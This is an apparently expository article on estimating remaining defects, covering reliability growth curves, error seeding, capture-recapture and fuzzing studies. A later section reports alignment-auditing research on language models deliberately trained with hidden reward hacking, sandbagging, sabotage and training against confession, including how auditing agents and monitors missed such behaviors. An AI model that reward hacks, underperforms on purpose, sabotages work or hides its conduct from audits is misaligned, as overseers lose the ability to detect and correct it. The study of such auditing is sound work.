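Suppose a test has produced 90 failures by day 46, and the failure rate has fallen to 0.5 a day. The Goel-Okumoto curve with a = 100 and b = 0.05 matches both figures, and so does the Musa-Okumoto curve with λ0 = 23 and θ = 0.0425.

| | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| Failures by day 10 | 39 | 56 |
| Failures by day 46 | 90 | 90 |
| Failure rate on day 46 | 0.5 a day | 0.5 a day |
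| Further failures by day 460 | 10 | 54 |
| Failure rate on day 460 | practically zero | one in 20 days |

Under Goel-Okumoto, those 10 are all the failures there will ever be.

In this example, the first row would help a tester choose between the curves, because they differ by 17 failures on day 10. The choice is harder with fewer failures. *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) includes simulations by Ariela Sofer and Douglas Miller in which programs failed 40 times on average in 100 units of time. They fitted an exponential curve (Goel-Okumoto), a logarithmic curve (Musa-Okumoto) and a power law to each complete record, then forecast the number of failures in the next 25 units. When the failures came from a logarithmic curve and the expected number was 3.2, the forecasts averaged 1.6 for the exponential curve, 3.3 for the logarithmic curve and 5.3 for the power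 law. When the failures came from an exponential curve and the expected number was 1.5, the averages were 1.5, 3.6 and 5.6. When they used whichever curve fitted best, the forecasts were on average 8% too low in the first case and 30% too high in the second.

Miller had earlier proved a more general result: if testing is random with unchanging probabilities and all repairs are perfect, the failure rate must be "completely monotone". Roughly, this means that the rate falls, the fall slows down, and the slowing is itself smooth in a precise sense. But virtually any curve with this property can occur. Sofer and Miller concluded that forecasts from a single family of curves cannot be justified.

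### When another day of testing costs more than it saves

Let c be the cost of a day's testing and s the saving when testers catch a bug before release instead of after it. Testing until day T costs cT and saves s·m(T). The difference is greatest when its derivative, s·λ(T) − c, is zero, so the best time to stop is when

λ(T) = c/s.

Under a cost-based release rule, testing continues while the failure rate is high enough that the bugs found in another day are worth more than the day costs. Okumoto and Goel published a rule of this kind in 1979.

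At $5,000 per day of testing and $10,000 per bug, the threshold is 0.5 bugs a day. For the Goel-Okumoto curve above, 5e^(−0.05T) = 0.5 gives T = 20·ln 10, or 46 days, with 100e^(−2.3) = 10 bugs expected to remain. The developer knowingly releases a program that probably has about ten bugs, because finding them by testing would cost more than $10,000 each.

The rule gives the same day under Musa-Okumoto because it depends only on the current rate, which is the same for both curves. A lower threshold gives different days. If an escaped bug costs an extra $1 million, testing should continue until the rate falls to 0.005 failures a day. The Goel-Okumoto curve reaches this rate on day 138 and the Musa-Okumoto curve on about day 4,700, nearly 13 years after testing began. A manager could ignore both curves and wait for the observed rate to reach the threshold, but measuring a rate of one failure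 in 200 days also takes years.

The rule also treats all bugs as equally costly. Bugs that testers find late tend to be small and would affect fewer users, so the true saving per bug probably falls as testing goes on, which would favor an earlier release. Security bugs are an exception, because an attacker may look for a bug that ordinary users almost never trigger. Musa and Ackerman count the cost of failures after release instead of the cost of bugs, and choose the target failure rate that minimizes this cost plus the cost of testing.

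### What real failure records show

Musa and Ackerman give an example with 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time. Under a model with the same exponential form as Goel-Okumoto, the estimated total is 105, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 115. That limit accounts only for chance variation, on the assumption that the curve has the right shape. Under the logarithmic model that Musa and Ackerman describe in the same article, the total is infinite.

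Estimates of the total can be much worse than this. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, fitted the Jelinski-Moranda model to failure records that John Musa had collected under controlled conditions. For one system, the estimated N equaled the number of bugs already found after every failure from the 25th to the 38th. Each of these estimates implied that no bugs remained, but the program failed again after each one, except perhaps the last. For another system, the estimate of N was infinite for the first 150 failures because the intervals between failures were not getting longer. Simple trend tests showed reliability growth in only a few of Musa's 17 records.

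In almost every record that Littlewood and Sofer analyzed, the model made the program look more reliable than it was. They replaced maximum likelihood with a Bayesian calculation, which improved the predictions, but most were still too optimistic. They blame the model's assumption that all bugs are the same size. If large bugs tend to show up first, a graph of the failure rate against the number of repairs falls steeply and then flattens. The model fits a straight line to this graph, and a line through the early part reaches zero too soon. If this explanation is right, the fitted line should become less steep and start from a lower point as a record gets longer. They checked this, and it did so in all the records from Musa that they analyzed.

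IBM's service records show that some bugs cause failures far more often than others. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, Adams (1984) asked whether customers should install every repair in advance or wait for trouble. For one product, he estimated that 34% of the bugs would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use on one machine, while fewer than 2% would do so at least once in five years. Between these extremes, the number of bugs roughly tripled with each tenfold drop in failure rate. Multiplying the shares by the rates shows that the most failure-prone 2% account for about two-thirds of all failures and the 34% for less than 1%. The Musa-Okumoto curve implies equal numbers of bugs in each tenfold range of failure rates. This is closer to Adams's figures than assuming every bug has the same failure rate, but it still implies too few bugs with low rates.

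Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from removing a small number of frequent bugs early in a product's life. Because repairs sometimes introduced new bugs, he thought that typical users of code with a long service history should usually wait until a bug caused trouble before repairing it. His evidence is unusual because it relates failures to how much the software was used. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that IBM had usage figures because it charged customers by machine usage, whereas most public records lack such figures. Jones also calls the data set tiny.

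Comparing models on the same failure records measures their accuracy more directly. Miller's report includes a comparison by Peter Keiller and Miller, who fitted six growth curves to the first part of each of 20 failure records and forecast the number of failures in the rest. For Musa-Okumoto forecasts made halfway through the test period, the median error was about a third of the number of failures still to come. Three of the 20 forecasts were within 3%, but one was 12.5 failures when 3 followed, and another was about 45 when 81 followed. Keiller and Miller judged many of the models useful where only moderate reliability is required, but none adequate for safety-critical software.

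Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, made a larger comparison with 60 records. They fitted six classical curves, including Goel-Okumoto but not Musa-Okumoto, to the first half of each record and used the best fit to forecast the second half. The median error was 15.5%. A neural network trained only on artificial curves generated from four of the classical models had a median error of 11.9% and did better on 38 of the 60 records. When they trained the network on records from other real projects instead, its median error rose to 12.6%.

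These errors look smaller than Keiller and Miller's partly because Kim and colleagues divide by all the failures so far, including those the forecaster already knew about. If 80 of 100 failures occur in the first half, a 15% error in the final total is 15 failures, or three-quarters of the 20 still to come. All six of their classical curves level off at a finite total, so we can't tell from the study whether a curve with no upper limit would have done better.

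The age of the data is another reason for caution. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024) argues that nearly all the data behind the models comes from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s, and that there is too little data to be confident that any model predicts consistently better than the others. Kim and colleagues include some open-source projects but also warn that their records may not represent modern, large-scale or safety-critical software.

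### A bound for bugs of any size

If nobody knows the sizes, one option is to assume the worst. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, showed that a program that started with N bugs has, after time t, an expected failure rate of at most

N/(e·t).

A bug of size λ contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate at time t. This contribution is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t). A larger bug would probably have been found and repaired by time t, and a smaller one would seldom cause a failure.

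For 100 bugs and 46 days of testing, the limit is 0.8 failures a day, compared with 0.5 in the example. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 0.005 a day would take about 7,360 days. The limit is proportional to 1/t, so a rate ten times lower requires ten times as much testing. The Musa-Okumoto rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t too.

This limit applies to the average over many possible tests. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, point out that a single bug of the worst size has a 37% chance of surviving the test. If it does, the actual failure rate is 1/t, which is 2.7 times the limit.

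The same reasoning limits the chance of failure after release. Suppose a program has one bug, which developers remove if it appears in testing, and users run the program for as long as the testers did. If the bug has probability x of causing no failure during the test, it has the same probability of causing none during use. The probability that users see no failure is therefore 1 − x + x², which has a minimum of 75% at x = ½. For five bugs the minimum is 0.75⁵, or 24%. Littlewood and Strigini's even odds lie between the minimums for two bugs (56%) and three (42%). The comparison is loose because their odds apply after a test without failures, while Bishop and Bloomfield's calculation also covers tests in which the bug appeared and developers removed it.

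The bound doesn't use the observed failures, so a developer can calculate it before testing starts, but it requires a value for N. To compare the bound with field data from a telephone switch, Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, assumed 50% more bugs than had been detected. The switch's reliability dropped suddenly after about 0.1 years of use. Bishop suggests that the drop may have coincided with the move from field trials to full operation, a change of use that the bound doesn't cover. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less pessimistic limit by also assuming that the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, a pattern for which they cite earlier research.

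### Which assumptions fuzzing breaks

All three models and the bound assume that developers repair each bug at its first failure without adding new ones. Adams's records contradict this for ordinary software. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) gives a variant by Goel and Okumoto in which the rate before failure i is [N − p(i − 1)]φ. If p is the probability that a repair works, p = 1 gives the Jelinski-Moranda model. Bishop and Bloomfield correct the bound for repairs that take several attempts. If each bug causes d failures before it is gone, the bound becomes N·d/(e·t).

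Bugs usually aren't repaired during a fuzzing campaign, so the fuzzer triggers the same bug repeatedly and the tester counts only the first crash. This produces the right record as long as the tester can tell which crashes have the same cause. If the tester mistakes different crashes from one bug for separate bugs, the cumulative bug count keeps rising after no new bugs are left to find. Any bugs hidden behind an unrepaired one would also be missing from the record until a later campaign.

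The models also assume that testing resembles use, but fuzzing does not. A growth curve fitted to the bugs a fuzzer has found can therefore forecast only what that fuzzer will go on to find, which is enough for the cost rule if the saving per bug is known. Musa and Ackerman use a single number to adjust for the difference in speed between testing and use. In their example, testing reveals failures twice as fast as use because testers avoid repeating themselves. A single number is not enough if testing and use concentrate on different parts of the program.

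Bishop calculates how much this can matter for a program with an opening section and two branches, each ten lines long. In the example, 99% of test runs take the first branch and 1% the second, while users take each half the time. Bishop assumes that a bug is equally likely to be in any line and causes failures in proportion to how often that line runs. Bugs in the second branch then cause failures 50 times as often in use as in testing, those in the first branch about half as often, and those in the opening section equally often. The average of these three factors is 17, so the limit for users is 17 times the limit for testers. If the testing is evenly divided and the use is lopsided, the factor is 1. This suggests that a fuzzer that spreads its runs over the code gives more transferable results than one that spends nearly all its time in one place. Bishop warns, though, that perfectly balanced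 testing is probably not achievable for real programs, because of loops, shared subroutines and branches that depend on one another.

Constant effort is easier to achieve with a fuzzer than with human testers, who learn, take holidays and work harder before a deadline. Bishop shows that the bound also holds for separate tests, with the number of tests in place of t, and a fuzzer's log contains the number of inputs. The assumption of constant effort is therefore sound for a blackbox fuzzer with a fixed input distribution.

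A greybox fuzzer also breaks the bound, because it changes the sizes of the bugs. Suppose only inputs with the right four opening bytes can trigger a certain bug. Its size is at most one in 4.3 billion while the fuzzer chooses those bytes at random, but might be one in 1,000 once the fuzzer has kept an input with all four right. If that happens after 100 million inputs, the bound for one bug is 3.7 in a billion, and the actual probability is about 270,000 times higher. The growth curves can't describe this increase either, because in all three models the failure rate can only fall.

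Finally, fitting a growth curve requires failures, and Musa and Ackerman advise applying their method only to components large enough to contain about 25 bugs at the start. AFL ran on libjpeg-turbo for a week without a crash, so there are no failures to fit. We can still calculate the worst-case bound if we ignore the fact that AFL's probabilities changed. For ten initial bugs and 973 million inputs, the expected probability of a crash is at most 3.8 in a billion per input. But ten bugs is a guess, and we can't check it using a campaign without crashes.

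## Tests with planted defects and with several independent searchers

When a week of fuzzing produces no crash, a tester can only guess how many bugs the program contains. Two older methods reduce the guesswork. In error seeding, someone plants defects in the program and counts how many the search finds. In capture-recapture, two or more people or programs search separately, and the overlap between their lists indicates how many bugs they all missed.

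### Planting defects and scaling up

Harlan Mills proposed error seeding in 1972. Suppose a developer plants 50 bugs, and testers who don't know where they are find 40 of them, plus 24 bugs that nobody planted. The testers found 80% of the planted bugs. If they also found 80% of the natural ones, the program had 24/0.8 = 30 natural bugs, and six remain.

This estimate is uncertain because chance affects how many planted bugs are recovered. With 40 of 50 recovered, the 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate is about 67% to 89%, so the estimated number of natural bugs ranges from about 27 to 36. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) gives correct confidence limits for Mills's method.

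Assuming that planted and natural bugs are equally easy to find can cause a bigger error. If the testers find only 40% of the natural bugs, there were 60 of them and 36 remain. Planting more bugs would narrow the interval around 30 without moving it toward 60. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) attributes this objection to John Musa and colleagues, who argued in 1984 that the defects programmers create by accident are hard to imitate and that planted ones are much easier to find.

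### Comparing two searchers' lists

Basin avoided planting anything in 1973 by using a second tester. Suppose tester A finds 20 defects and tester B finds 15, with 10 on both lists. B found half of A's defects. If B finds half of all defects, there are 30 in total, and since the two have found 25 between them, five remain. For lists of n1 and n2 defects with m in common, the estimate is

n1·n2/m.

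Ecologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same result from independence. B found ten of the 20 defects that A found. If B's success doesn't depend on A's, B should also have found about half of the defects that A missed. B found five of those, so about five escaped both. For small samples they recommend a correction by Chapman, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 29.5 here and still produces an estimate when no defect is on both lists. They simulated 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty and measured how often each estimator led to the right decision about inspecting a document again. Chapman's did best, and it did better than the usual practice of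 never inspecting again.

The direction of the error follows from a short calculation. Let A find defect i with probability aᵢ and B with probability bᵢ. The expected overlap among N defects is N·(āb̄ + cov(a, b)), where ā and b̄ are the two averages and the covariance is positive if the same defects tend to be easy for both. For large numbers the estimate is therefore close to

N·āb̄/(āb̄ + cov(a, b)).

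A difference in skill does not by itself distort the estimate. If B finds every defect with the same probability, the covariance is zero however good A is. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low, and a negative one makes it too high. The next table gives average results for a program with 50 defects.

| How the searchers behave | A finds | B finds | Both find | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
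| Each finds any defect with probability ½ | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Both always find 10 obvious defects, and each finds any other with probability ¼ | 20 | 20 | 12.5 | 32 |
| Neither can find 20 of the defects, and each finds any other with probability ½ | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 30 |
| A finds 80% of one half of the defects and 20% of the other, and B the reverse | 25 | 25 | 8 | 78 |

More searchers can help with the obvious defects in the second row, because the counts of defects found by one, two or three people show that some are easier to find than others. The Chao and jackknife estimators use these counts, with searchers in place of draws. But the lists cannot reveal the shared blind spot in the third row, since a program with only 30 defects would produce the same lists. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention a variant by Bucholz and Laplante that uses reports from users after release.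 Bucholz and Laplante conceded that their estimate does not cover defects that nobody reports because they seldom cause trouble.

### What inspection records show

Most of the software evidence comes from inspections, in which several people separately read a document or a piece of code. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which inspections found 57% of defects on average, so a good estimate of the rest would be useful. Stephen Eick and colleagues applied capture-recapture to design inspections at Bell Labs in 1992 and 1993. In 13 inspection meetings, the number of defects found ranged from about 15 to about 200. Nobody knew the true totals, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said they did. This is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, because if the inspectors all missed the same kind of defect, an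 estimate that left it out would still seem plausible to them.

Briand and colleagues had a better check. In 1994 and 1995, software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center inspected eight versions of requirements documents for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. Each version contained 15 to 29 known defects, which people had made while writing the documents and the experimenters had put back. Six to eight people inspected each version. Briand and colleagues then combined their defect lists to simulate every possible team of two to six inspectors and applied six estimators to each team's results.

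The estimates were generally too low, as expected from the formula if some defects are easy for everyone to find. Briand and colleagues considered a typical error above 20% unacceptable, and no estimator was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the jackknife was typically 27% too low. Chao's estimators were closer on average but occasionally far too high, and the worst estimate from a team of three was 15 times the true number. With four or more inspectors, the estimators that allow for defects of unequal difficulty did best, and Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife. They also mention a study in which inspectors estimated how much they had found with a median error of zero, but they consider a decision based only on such judgments less transparent.

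Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommend the same jackknife but that practical experience was lacking. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, pointed out that earlier evaluations had used documents with a known number of defects. They instead used requirements documents from a student project, which contained defects the students had made themselves. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a practical use in which successive batches of reports from paid testers serve as the captures.

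### Separate work is not independent work

Capture-recapture assumes that people who search separately miss bugs independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption behind a proposal by some engineers to have several teams write the same program and let a majority vote decide each output. This method works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

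They ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Knight and Leveson's group later traced some of these coincidences to programmers who had made the same logical mistake. Others came from different mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs.

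The experiment concerns joint failures instead of joint discoveries, but the covariance is the same for both, because a searcher who finds defect i with probability aᵢ misses it with probability 1 − aᵢ. Suppose two searchers each find half of all defects and both miss 40% of them. Then they also both find 40%, whereas each figure would be 25% if their searches were independent. The estimate is therefore 0.25/0.40, or about 63%, of the true number. Having the searchers work separately doesn't prevent this underestimate if some defects are harder to find than others.

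### Do planted bugs resemble natural ones?

Fuzzing researchers plant bugs to compare fuzzers, and their results also test Mills's assumption on a large scale. The best-known tool for this, LAVA, looks for input bytes that have little effect on the program and adds code that corrupts memory when those bytes take a particular value. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the programs also contained natural bugs that earlier researchers had publicly reported.

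| Program | Planted bugs found | Reported natural bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| file (identifies file types) | 72 of 72 | 0 of 4 |
| tcpdump (analyzes network traffic) | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |
| SQLite (a database) | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |

A tester who applied Mills's formula to the first row would conclude that the program had no natural bugs left, when it had at least four.

The fuzzers' configuration accounts for part of this gap. Most of the natural bugs cause a recognizable failure only with AddressSanitizer, a memory-error detector. Bundt and colleagues had left it off because LAVA's bugs crash the program without it. The 17 tcpdump bugs for which they had triggering inputs all required command-line options other than those the campaign used. The campaign therefore could not reveal these bugs, however easy they might have been to find with another setup. But an ordinary tester can make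 the same mistake, and testing with planted bugs would not expose it.

A bug's location also affects whether fuzzers find it. LAVA puts its bugs along a path that a sample input has already taken through the program, so they tend to lie close to code that fuzzers reach within an hour. The known triggering inputs for SQLite's natural bugs pass through 10,454 blocks, and the fuzzers never reached 34% of those blocks. In file, they missed only 13 of 1,831 blocks and still found none of the four bugs, two of which did not need AddressSanitizer. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had fuzzed file for years, and Bundt and colleagues suggest that the easy bugs were already gone. Error seeding in general has this problem, because the natural defects in a well-tested program are those that earlier tests missed, and the planted ones have not been through those tests.

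The recovery rate also depends on tricks that work mainly on planted bugs. In 24-hour runs, plain AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs. AFL found 655 when Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of constants extracted from the program, which included the values that LAVA's checks test for. To prevent this, later versions of LAVA required three input values to satisfy an equation, but some fuzzers made the equation easy by setting two of the values to 0 or 1.

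### Language models with a planted behavior

A language model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave is the counterpart of a planted bug. In an auditing game, people or auditing agents try to identify the behavior without being told what it is. The first such game at Anthropic, in 2025, used a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. Three of the four human teams identified the objective. With only four attempts, a 95% interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%, and all four teams investigated the same model, so the result can't be generalized to other behaviors.

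People also can't play the same game again once they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately underperform on tests, reports a game with ten models and one team of auditors. It states that such a design cannot produce detection rates and is mainly useful for showing how methods fail.

Automated agents can start afresh as often as necessary. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of single runs and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the runs were independent and the combining agent always recognized a correct answer, four runs would be enough to reach 43% (1 − 0.87⁴). Anthropic pooled "many" runs, so either the runs tended to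 fail together or the combining step discarded some correct answers. Both rates may be too high for new cases, because Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent.

A second Anthropic agent searched broadly for worrying behavior and found seven of ten planted behaviors, though a person still had to review the conversations it selected. One reader of the announcement worried that Anthropic's agents had missed deliberate underperformance on research and hard-coded answers to coding tests, which the reader considered among the more dangerous behaviors. The reader also included self-promotion in that group, but the agents had found it.

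#### Recovery rates in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of results so far. They planted 14 behaviors, one at a time, in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. For each behavior, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

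The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings of texts for the target model to continue. Giving the agent access to the target model's internal activity helped on some models but never as much as the best chat-based tools.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned the behavior from fictional documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations demonstrating the behavior and had then received training that explicitly penalized confessions. The best tool overall reached 86.6% on the easiest models, but no tool beat ordinary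 chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest.

The differences between behaviors were even larger.

| Planted behavior | Ordinary chat | With an additional tool |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, with conversations from the auditing tool Petri |
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with conversations from Petri |
| Opposition to AI regulation (easiest training only) | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, with varied text openings |
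| Praising only Anthropic's researchers | rarely | 14 or 15 of 16, with the model writing the user's messages |

Petri turns seed instructions into conversations with the target model. Its standard seeds concentrate on a narrow set of scenarios, mostly opportunities for serious sabotage. Agents that read Petri's results explored less on their own.

An auditor who runs one agent twice and compares the lists can underestimate the total number of behaviors, as the first and third rows show. If a model had 100 unwanted behaviors, 50 as easy to find under ordinary chat as the first row and 50 as hard as the third, each run would find about 50, and about 44 would appear in both. Capture-recapture would then estimate a total of 57. The two runs would have found 56 of these, so the audit would look almost complete even though 44 behaviors remained undiscovered. Repeated runs of the same agent always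 have this bias, because the covariance of a searcher with itself is a variance and can't be negative.

Two agents with different strengths give a better estimate. If half of 100 behaviors were like animal welfare and half like deferring to users, the ordinary agent and the agent with Petri's conversations would find about 60 and 61, with 36 in common. The estimate would be 103, assuming the two agents' runs were otherwise independent. But different tools can still miss the same behavior. None of the five tools that inspect the model's internal activity helped the agent find the favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers, which ordinary chat also usually missed.

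#### From planted behaviors to natural ones

Suppose an audit of a new model finds six natural unwanted behaviors. Mills's formula gives a total of about 12 with the average recovery rate for AuditBench's easiest models, and 27 with the rate for its hardest. The benchmark doesn't show which group a new model resembles, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know.

The error could go in either direction. Narrow training of this kind leaves readable traces inside a model, which may make planted behaviors easier to find than ones that arise diffusely from ordinary training. But many natural behaviors are not hidden at all, whereas AuditBench's models had learned not to confess. The scoring is also more generous than a real audit, because the agent knew there was a behavior to find and a classifier with the right answer picked it out of ten guesses. A real auditor has to determine which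 of the ten are true. Developers also tend to remove the natural behaviors their own tests reveal, so the remaining ones may be harder to find, as with the bugs in file.

In a blind test of Anthropic's auditing procedure, the search found evidence that the final report left out. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 conversations per model from some 700 seed instructions. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all three within two hours and accused neither of the harmless models. The summaries of individual conversations had almost always noted the sabotage, but the agent dropped this evidence when it condensed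 thousands of them into one report. The same conversations therefore gave a recovery rate of one in three or three in three, depending on how they were reviewed. Both rates are for an easy case, because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

### How often different models make the same errors

Agents built on models from different companies may not be independent searchers, because the models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how alike such models are on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 71 models, the corresponding figures were 60% and 33%.

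Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, but some models from different companies also agreed closely. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for company and design. If the same is true of audits, replacing two weak agents with two strong ones would leave fewer behaviors undiscovered, but the two strong agents could share a larger fraction of their misses.

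Two models sometimes give the same wrong answer because that answer is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each pair of models with how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. The correction matters when testing whether two models are related. For capture-recapture, the reason for the agreement doesn't matter, because a question that is hard for every model creates positive covariance just as a common origin does.

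A more serious limitation is that these studies mostly measure whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while capture-recapture depends on how often both are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports data on both. When its models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. All 15 models failed on 1.6% of the questions, or one in 62. If each model had missed half the questions independently of the others, all 15 would have failed on about one in 33,000.

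The same data show why an auditor should not put findings to a vote. The majority answer of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Voting discards a correct answer that only one model gives. An auditor can keep a finding from a single agent if a person can check the conversation behind it.

Searching for defects is more like an audit than answering exam questions is. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five models look for flaws in BIXBench, a set of test tasks for AI agents in which experts had already identified natural defects. Gemini 3.0 Flash found 45.8% of these defects, and the five models together found 83.3%. Five independent searchers, each as good as Gemini 3.0 Flash, would have found about 95%. With added summaries of how agents had attempted the tasks, Gemini 3.0 Flash found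 66.7%, but the five models together found only 87.5%. The other models had probably already found most of the extra defects that Gemini 3.0 Flash found, although two of them did worse with the summaries.

Pooling different models therefore finds considerably more, but these results don't justify treating the models as independent. An overlap estimate from their findings is more likely to be too low than too high, unless the agents have deliberately different specialties. Sharing a judge model adds another blind spot. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when one model grades another's answers, it marks wrong answers as right if it would have made the same error. If two auditing agents rely on one judge, any behavior the judge fails to recognize will be missing from both lists, however different the agents are.

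## Fuzzing experiments that estimate the chance of a new discovery

An estimate of the chance of a new discovery is easier to check than an estimate of how many bugs remain, because the tester can keep the fuzzer running and count how often it reaches something new. The first of the four studies that Böhme and various co-authors have carried out since 2018 did not yet compare its estimates with such counts, but it showed where the estimates go wrong.

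### Ten campaigns on each of six programs

For the main experiment in *STADS*, Böhme ran AFL on six programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, with ten 100-hour campaigns per program, or 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. All ten campaigns on a program started from the same files. Böhme treated each path as a species and estimated the share found so far by dividing the number of paths found by Chao's estimate of the total. The table gives averages for four of the programs.

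| Program | After 6 hours | After 48 hours | After 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json (reads JSON files) | 2,612 paths (98.7%) | 2,657 (99.9%) | 2,665 (99.9%) |
| FFmpeg (audio and video) | 2,420 (71.8%) | 2,554 (99.3%) | 2,568 (99.6%) |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 1,041 (86.3%) | 1,356 (93.3%) | 1,444 (88.6%) |
| libxml2 (reads XML files) | 5,071 (57.3%) | 6,672 (67.3%) | 7,656 (66.0%) |

The percentages were a good guide for json, since another 94 hours of fuzzing found only 53 more paths. For FFmpeg, the six-hour figure implies about 950 missing paths, but AFL found only 148 of them by the end. The libxml2 percentage fell slightly after hour 48 because the estimated total grew faster than the number of paths found. Böhme continued the libxml2 campaigns to 800 hours, by which time AFL had found 10,846 paths on average, more than the total of about 9,900 implied by the figures at hour 48.

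Early estimates of the total number of paths were often far off. Nobody knows the true number, so Böhme used each campaign's own estimate at hour 100 as the reference. After one minute, the estimate for json was about seven times the reference value, and the one for FFmpeg was a tenth of it. The average error fell below 10% within 12 hours for four programs and within 48 hours for OpenSSL and libxml2. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the error at hour 100 is zero by definition.

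He also forecast how many paths AFL would have found up to four hours later. From hour 18 on, these forecasts were within 2% of the actual number for all six programs. This is a weak test for a program like json, where the number of paths rose by only 1.7% between hours 6 and 48, so a forecast of no new paths would also have been within 2%.

Böhme did not know the true discovery probability, so he checked whether repeated campaigns gave similar estimates. The Good-Turing estimates for one program stayed within the same order of magnitude, while those for different programs differed by up to four orders of magnitude. The estimate is therefore reproducible but may not be accurate, since ten runs of the same fuzzer could all be wrong in the same way.

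### The last find and the next jump

AFL displays the time since it last found a new path, which a tester might use to estimate how long the next find will take. In the week-long libjpeg-turbo campaign, the probability of finding a new path implied by this time often changed several times a minute, by up to four orders of magnitude.

Chance explains much of this variation. If every input has the same small probability of reaching a new path, one wait in a hundred is shorter than 1% of the average and one in a hundred is longer than 4.6 times the average, a 460-fold difference. A campaign that finds thousands of paths will include more extreme waits. Discoveries also come in bursts, because each new path gives a greybox fuzzer another input to alter. Böhme took the median of the last 11 waits, but it still moved by one to three orders of magnitude and lagged behind the campaign. The Good-Turing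 estimate is steadier because it uses all the singletons from the campaign.

AFL's built-in stopping rule has a similar weakness. Once AFL has gone through its pool of inputs about 100 times, the rule ends the campaign after any full pass without a new path. It would have stopped the OpenSSL campaign at hour six, missing 400 paths that appeared by hour 100. The same rule would have kept the FFmpeg campaign running past hour 48 for about a dozen more paths.

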